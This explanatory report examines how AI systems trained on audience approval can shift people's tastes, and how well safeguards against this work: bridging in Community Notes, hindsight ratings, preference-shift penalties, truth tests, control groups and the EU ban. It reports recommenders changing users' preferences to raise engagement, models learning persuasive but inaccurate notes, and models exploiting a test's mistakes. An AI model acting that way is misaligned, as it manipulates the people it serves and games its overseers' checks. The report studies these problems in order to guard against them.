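Approval stays at 0.96 throughout, so a developer watching the likes would see nothing unusual. But with the tastes they had in round 1, the people on the street would have disliked the event in round 20. The system earns no extra reward from this shift in tastes, since its reward is the same in every round. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't stop it from changing them by accident.

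The steady movement depends on the assumption that earlier ideas in the archive lie behind the current taste, which makes a step back less novel than a step forward. The formula alone doesn't favour either side, because an event at −0.2 is as far from the present taste as one at +0.2. If the system chose a side at random each time, taste would typically end up only about 0.22 from where it began after 20 rounds. Real ideas can differ in many ways at once, and an archive discourages going back but not sideways, so the true drift could fall anywhere between the random and steady cases.

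In the model, changes in taste also last, whereas changes in opinion mostly faded in the persuasion experiments. If taste slips back each round by a tenth of its distance from the starting point, it reaches 0.44 after 20 rounds and never passes 0.5. Reducing the novelty weight, λ, also slows the drift in proportion, and setting it to zero removes the drift, though a system that plans ahead could still have other incentives to move the audience. The outcome then depends mainly on α, the share of the gap that people close after seeing an idea, and on how long the change lasts.

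### Do feeds change people?

The best available clues come from field experiments, although these tested feeds that rank existing posts and mostly measured political opinions. Before 2026, they mostly found no detectable effect. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. Those users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine also found little evidence that the software kept people in bubbles of similar views.

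Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might come too late to reveal its effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

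Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which matches the result from Meta.

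People's choice of accounts may explain the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. Those who later left the ranked feed kept following them, so the chronological feed still showed similar posts. The earlier null results therefore don't prove that ranked feeds have no effect, because an effect could have occurred years before the experiments and persisted after users left the ranked feed.

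Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues move more easily than political identity, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the browser-extension experiment on X, which made feeds more or less hostile, did affect feelings towards the other party. The kind of posts a feed promotes may therefore matter more than whether an algorithm ranks them.

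The X experiment doesn't show that rewarding engagement caused the shift. Platforms can have other aims, and the researchers mention owners' objectives as one reason effects may differ between platforms. The users who showed the effect were also unusual, since they had already switched away from X's default feed.

The accounts people follow reflect their taste more closely than their answers about Ukraine do, because following an account is a choice to see more of it. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. This suggests α is above zero for some people. The experiment can't show how large α is, because the researchers didn't measure how far the promoted posts were from what each user had liked before.

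## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Bridging, which favours content that opponents agree on, has more evidence from real audiences than any other safeguard. It keeps one-sided posts from winning, but it also leaves many accurate posts unpublished. Separate truth tests can block false claims outright, though more false claims get through as the model tries more drafts. Penalties for changing people's tastes have worked only in simulation. Each safeguard acts at a different point in the loop, so a developer would need several.

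### Bridging

Suppose 90 drivers and 10 cyclists see two of the model's ideas. All the drivers and none of the cyclists like turning a cycle lane into parking. A repair morning for cars and bikes appeals to 63 drivers and 7 cyclists, or 70% of each group. The parking idea wins on total likes, 90 to 70, but the repair morning wins under bridging, which rewards approval across groups.

The best-known bridging system is X's Community Notes, called Birdwatch until 2022. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe an algorithm that predicts each rating, from 0 to 1, as:

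rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is the viewpoint that note n appeals to. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, which determines whether everyone sees it. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings rather than from questions about politics, so people who usually disagree get opposite values.

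In the example, let drivers have a viewpoint of +1 and cyclists −1, with μ at 0.2 and everyone equally generous.

| Idea | Drivers' average | Cyclists' average | Viewpoint, fₙ | Helpfulness, iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Repair morning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The 2022 algorithm published notes that scored at least 0.40, so only the repair morning would pass. The real calculation also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so a note scores high only if people with different viewpoints rate it well.

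In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful, the reduction was 22%. Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to choose their algorithm, so the 41% figure may overstate its effect. In a second survey, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%, although they had to meet a lower standard than published notes.

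The rule may also change how people rate. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied raters' behaviour around March 2022, when Twitter replaced majority voting with bridging, and concluded that the change reduced polarization. Twitter had announced the new rule to raters, so knowing about it may have contributed to the effect.

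### What bridging leaves out

Helpful notes often don't get enough agreement among raters to be published. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Even when every rater was honest, more than 40% of the helpful notes went unpublished.

The loss is probably greatest on divisive subjects. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that can be proved or disproved. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). After influencers claimed that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, people and AI systems both submitted corrections, but none passed. The research company NewsGuard found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it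 examined before the 2026 midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

An idea generator would have the same drawback with good but divisive ideas, such as closing a street to cars. It might also miss some divisions. X's algorithm places raters on a single line, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines whether this ignores a second kind of disagreement. For example, an idea could appeal to both drivers and cyclists but annoy people over 70. *Two Fault Lines* also points out that a note needs ratings from both sides to pass, and a small community may never supply them.

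Bridging also needs negative ratings, which a like button doesn't collect. Another way to change the signal is to survey people about what they want to see, but their answers can favour their own political side. Ideas can also be rewritten in neutral words before they are rated, as Gu and colleagues did, but this can't correct a mistaken idea.

### AI writers on Community Notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training AI note writers on bridged ratings. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, and software would combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which would be the reward. People would still decide which notes to publish.

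The researchers, some of whom worked on Community Notes at X, warned that a model could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or that its notes could converge on a bland style that offends nobody. To counter blandness, they suggested also rewarding notes with a new style or approach. That reward would combine approval and novelty, although writing a correction is less open-ended than generating an idea.

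X began allowing AI writers on Community Notes in September 2025. In the first seven months, it published 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. But in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that X published 13.1% of the notes from their own AI writer and 18.0% of human notes on the same posts.

The two results can both be right. X gave AI writers only posts that users had already flagged, and human notes did well on those posts too, so much of the AI writers' overall lead may come from the choice of posts. Li and Bakker's AI notes were also at a disadvantage because they usually appeared after the human notes and so got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When the researchers counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at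 0.21 compared with 0.18.

The AI notes bridged political divides less well than these averages suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters were also more likely to say the AI notes weren't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke literally.

X trained part of its AI note writer on ratings, unlike Li and Bakker. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two versions of the Grok language model, one trained on what raters had found helpful. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. The evaluation doesn't separate the two versions or measure accuracy, so it can't show whether training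 on approval made the notes better or less truthful.

The published notes increasingly come from a few sources. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* described the people behind the bots as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. By October 2026, DiResta had found that X ran the six dominant AI writers. X therefore writes many of the notes and runs the system that scores them, although the scoring code and data are public.

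Bridging also takes up many people's time. R Street Institute counted about 304 ratings for every published AI note and 908 for every published human note. A neighbourhood account with 400 viewers a day could hardly collect that many for each idea. De, Slaughter and colleagues found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) that raters' suggestions made AI-drafted notes more helpful. Yet X published fewer of these joint notes than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

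### Ratings given in hindsight

People can judge a plan for a street party better after the event, but waiting for their ratings would slow training.

*RLHS* (2025) simulates the outcome of a model's advice instead of waiting for it. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before rating the advice, so advice that promises too much can lose its appeal. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, training this way benefited users more than training on immediate ratings, and their satisfaction stayed high.

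The simulated outcome is another proxy. If the simulation leaves out the fact that the road can't be closed, the party will still look like a success. Predictions are likely to be worst for unfamiliar ideas, which are the ones a novelty reward encourages. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may be inadequate when consequences unfold over many stages.

Hindsight also helps little when people never discover that an answer was wrong, as the Claude users' ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest.

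### Penalizing changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty for recommenders that change users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their simulation, users' tastes changed in response to the recommendations they saw. The researchers judged the recommendations by three sets of tastes, and the penalty favoured recommendations that did well by all three.

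| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | Engagement without the penalty | Engagement with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes the recommender had produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A platform's operators see only the engagement in the first row, which fell by 30%. Without the penalty, the recommender looked successful because it had changed what its users liked.

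The drift example in the previous section shows another possible cost. There, an event at a distance d from the street's current taste earned 0.4d for novelty and lost d² in approval. Suppose the reward also subtracts e², where e is the event's distance from the street's original taste. The system then maximizes

0.4d − d² − e²

If taste has already moved by t, then e = t + d, and the best step is d = (0.2 − t)/2. Taste still moves a quarter of the way towards each event. After 20 rounds it has moved by 0.19 instead of 1.00, and it never passes 0.20. But the step also shrinks, from 0.10 in the first round to less than 0.01 in the twentieth. In this simple model, the penalty stops drift by making the events nearly identical. Real ideas can vary in other directions, so they might lose less novelty.

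The penalty also requires an estimate of what people would have liked without the system. It would discourage welcome changes, such as a resident learning to enjoy chess, as well as harmful ones.

A simpler safeguard is to limit how far ahead the system optimizes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender polarized its users because this led to more clicks later in the session, so rewarding it only for the current click would have removed that incentive. The drawback is that such a system can't learn to favour an idea that takes weeks to catch on.

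The short-horizon limit also has to cover how developers choose between versions of a model, because repeatedly copying the best-scoring versions undid the limit in Krueger and colleagues' game. A short horizon also doesn't stop accidental drift, as happened with the street's changing taste.

### Testing truth separately

None of these safeguards directly checks whether a post is true. A developer can add a truth score to the reward as another weighted term, or reject any draft that fails a separate test for truth.

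If truthfulness is only one weighted term in an idea's score, a high enough score on the other terms can make up for a falsehood. Meta weighted safety this way when it trained chatbots on users' heart reactions, and safety violations still rose. Rejecting false ideas outright, as Corbitt did with headlines, avoids this problem.

Rejecting every draft that fails the test still lets some falsehoods through, and the risk grows with the number of drafts. Suppose one draft in ten is false, the test misses one false draft in 20, and readers prefer a false draft whenever one passes. The chance that at least one false draft passes is 0.5% if the model writes one draft, 5% if it writes ten, and 39% if it writes 100.

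Checking the winning draft with a second test would help if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. If the second test also missed one falsehood in 20, and the account posted nothing when the winner failed it, the 39% would fall to about 2%. But tests that use similar language models may miss the same falsehoods. Training can also teach a model to exploit a test's mistakes, as it did when Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their training data.

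A test can also reject drafts for the wrong reason. In the main groups of posts, X's note writer submitted notes on only 12% to 30% of the posts it had drafted notes for. But some of its filters predict whether raters will like a note, which adds to the pressure to please them. Another filter comes closer to checking whether a note is true. If a post contains pictures or video, the filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources. For notes that raters help revise, X's software rejects drafts with low estimated accuracy but tries again up to ten times, which gives a false note more chances to pass.

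Strict tests also reject true claims when the evidence is hard to find. DiResta's bot often can't read official explanations, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. An idea generator would have this problem most often with new ideas, since less has been written about them. The test should therefore check a post's factual claims, such as a statement that the council has approved a road closure, but not require proof that anyone has tried the idea before.

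### Consent, panels and control groups

Disclosure means telling people that a model writes the posts and learns from their reactions. X labels AI-written notes for the people who rate them. Unlike the researchers who tested AI on r/ChangeMyView, Wojcik and colleagues asked their survey participants for consent. They also explained the study afterwards and showed the control group the notes it had missed.

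Disclosure is easy to provide but offers limited protection, since the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments persuaded people who knew to expect persuasion. People who know that their likes train a model may also use them strategically.

To detect drift, a developer could ask a new random sample of residents each month to rate the latest ideas. A rotating panel avoids relying on people who have grown used to the model's posts. If regular followers like the ideas much more than the panel does, the audience may have changed. But followers chose to follow the account, so they may have had different tastes from the start.

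A control group can separate these explanations. Before launch, the developer randomly assigns residents to see posts by either the trained model or the starting model, and both groups rate the same set of ideas. Suppose that after six months, approval of quizzes has risen from 50% to 65% in the trained-model group and from 50% to 55% in the control group. Training would account for 10 of the 15 percentage points. The developer must also survey people who have stopped reading, because otherwise a change in who reads the posts could be mistaken for a change in taste.

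With 200 people in each group, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance, and with 2,000 in each, that margin falls to about three points. Neighbours also talk and share posts, so the developer may need to assign whole streets to each group, which takes even more people.

A control group can only measure drift, so someone must still decide how much is acceptable and stop the training if it goes further. No published study appears to have kept a control group throughout repeated training on a live audience's approval.

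### Six changes to a simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested changes to a whole platform on a simulated network of 500 users. GPT-4o mini played each user, with a profile based on American survey data. The users posted about news stories, reposted and followed one another for 10,000 steps.

Even the basic network became politically divided and unequal. Division averaged −0.84 on a scale where −1 means users follow only their own side. The most partisan users also attracted slightly more followers.

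| Change | Main effect | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Show posts by people a user doesn't follow in order of time | Spread attention much more evenly | Strengthened the link between partisanship and influence |
| Favour posts with fewer reposts | Spread attention somewhat more evenly | Didn't reduce division |
| Show more posts from the other side | Little | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
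| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | Weakened the link between partisanship and influence | Concentrated attention on fewer posts |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more | Hardly changed the division or inequality |
| Hide profiles when users choose whom to follow | Little | Slightly increased inequality |

Larooij and Törnberg call the fourth change bridging, but unlike Community Notes, it scores posts by their text rather than by who approves of them. It reduced the division only to −0.74, which one of the five runs of the basic network also reached.

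The researchers made the changes stronger than a real platform probably would, so they treat the effects as upper limits. They also caution that language models may carry biases and are hard to check against real behaviour. The experiment tests ways of displaying posts rather than ways of training the models that write them, because no model in the network learned from approval.

Such simulations may still help researchers choose what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses them this way because experiments with browser extensions are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict access.

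### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour or are meant to, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The law firm Wiggin adds that the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

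The ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It could therefore cover a model that learned to manipulate people from its audience's reactions without anyone planning it. But the ban requires significant harm, which probably excludes most flattery and a gradual change in a street's taste for quizzes. The European Commission's published guidelines on how it interprets the ban aren't binding.

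### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | One-sided approval | Surveys and live use on Twitter and X | Blocks many accurate but divisive posts |
| Hindsight ratings | Advice that pleases people before it fails | Simulations and experiments with people | Relies on predicted consequences |
| Preference-shift penalty | Changing people to make them easier to please | Simulation | May suppress novelty and welcome changes |
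| Short planning horizon | Deliberate changes to later preferences | Simple games and simulations | Doesn't stop accidental drift |
| Outright truth test | False claims that win approval | Corbitt's headline training | Lets more through as drafts multiply |
| Disclosure and consent | Undisclosed experiments and influence | Lin and colleagues' experiments, which suggest limited protection | People can know about persuasion and still be persuaded |
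| Rotating panel and control group | Unnoticed drift | Randomized feed experiments, but none with repeated training | Measures drift without preventing it |
| Changes to the feed | Division and unequal attention | Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network | Small effects, often with drawbacks |
| EU ban | Seriously harmful manipulation | The law's text, with no test of its effect | Probably excludes flattery and slow drift |
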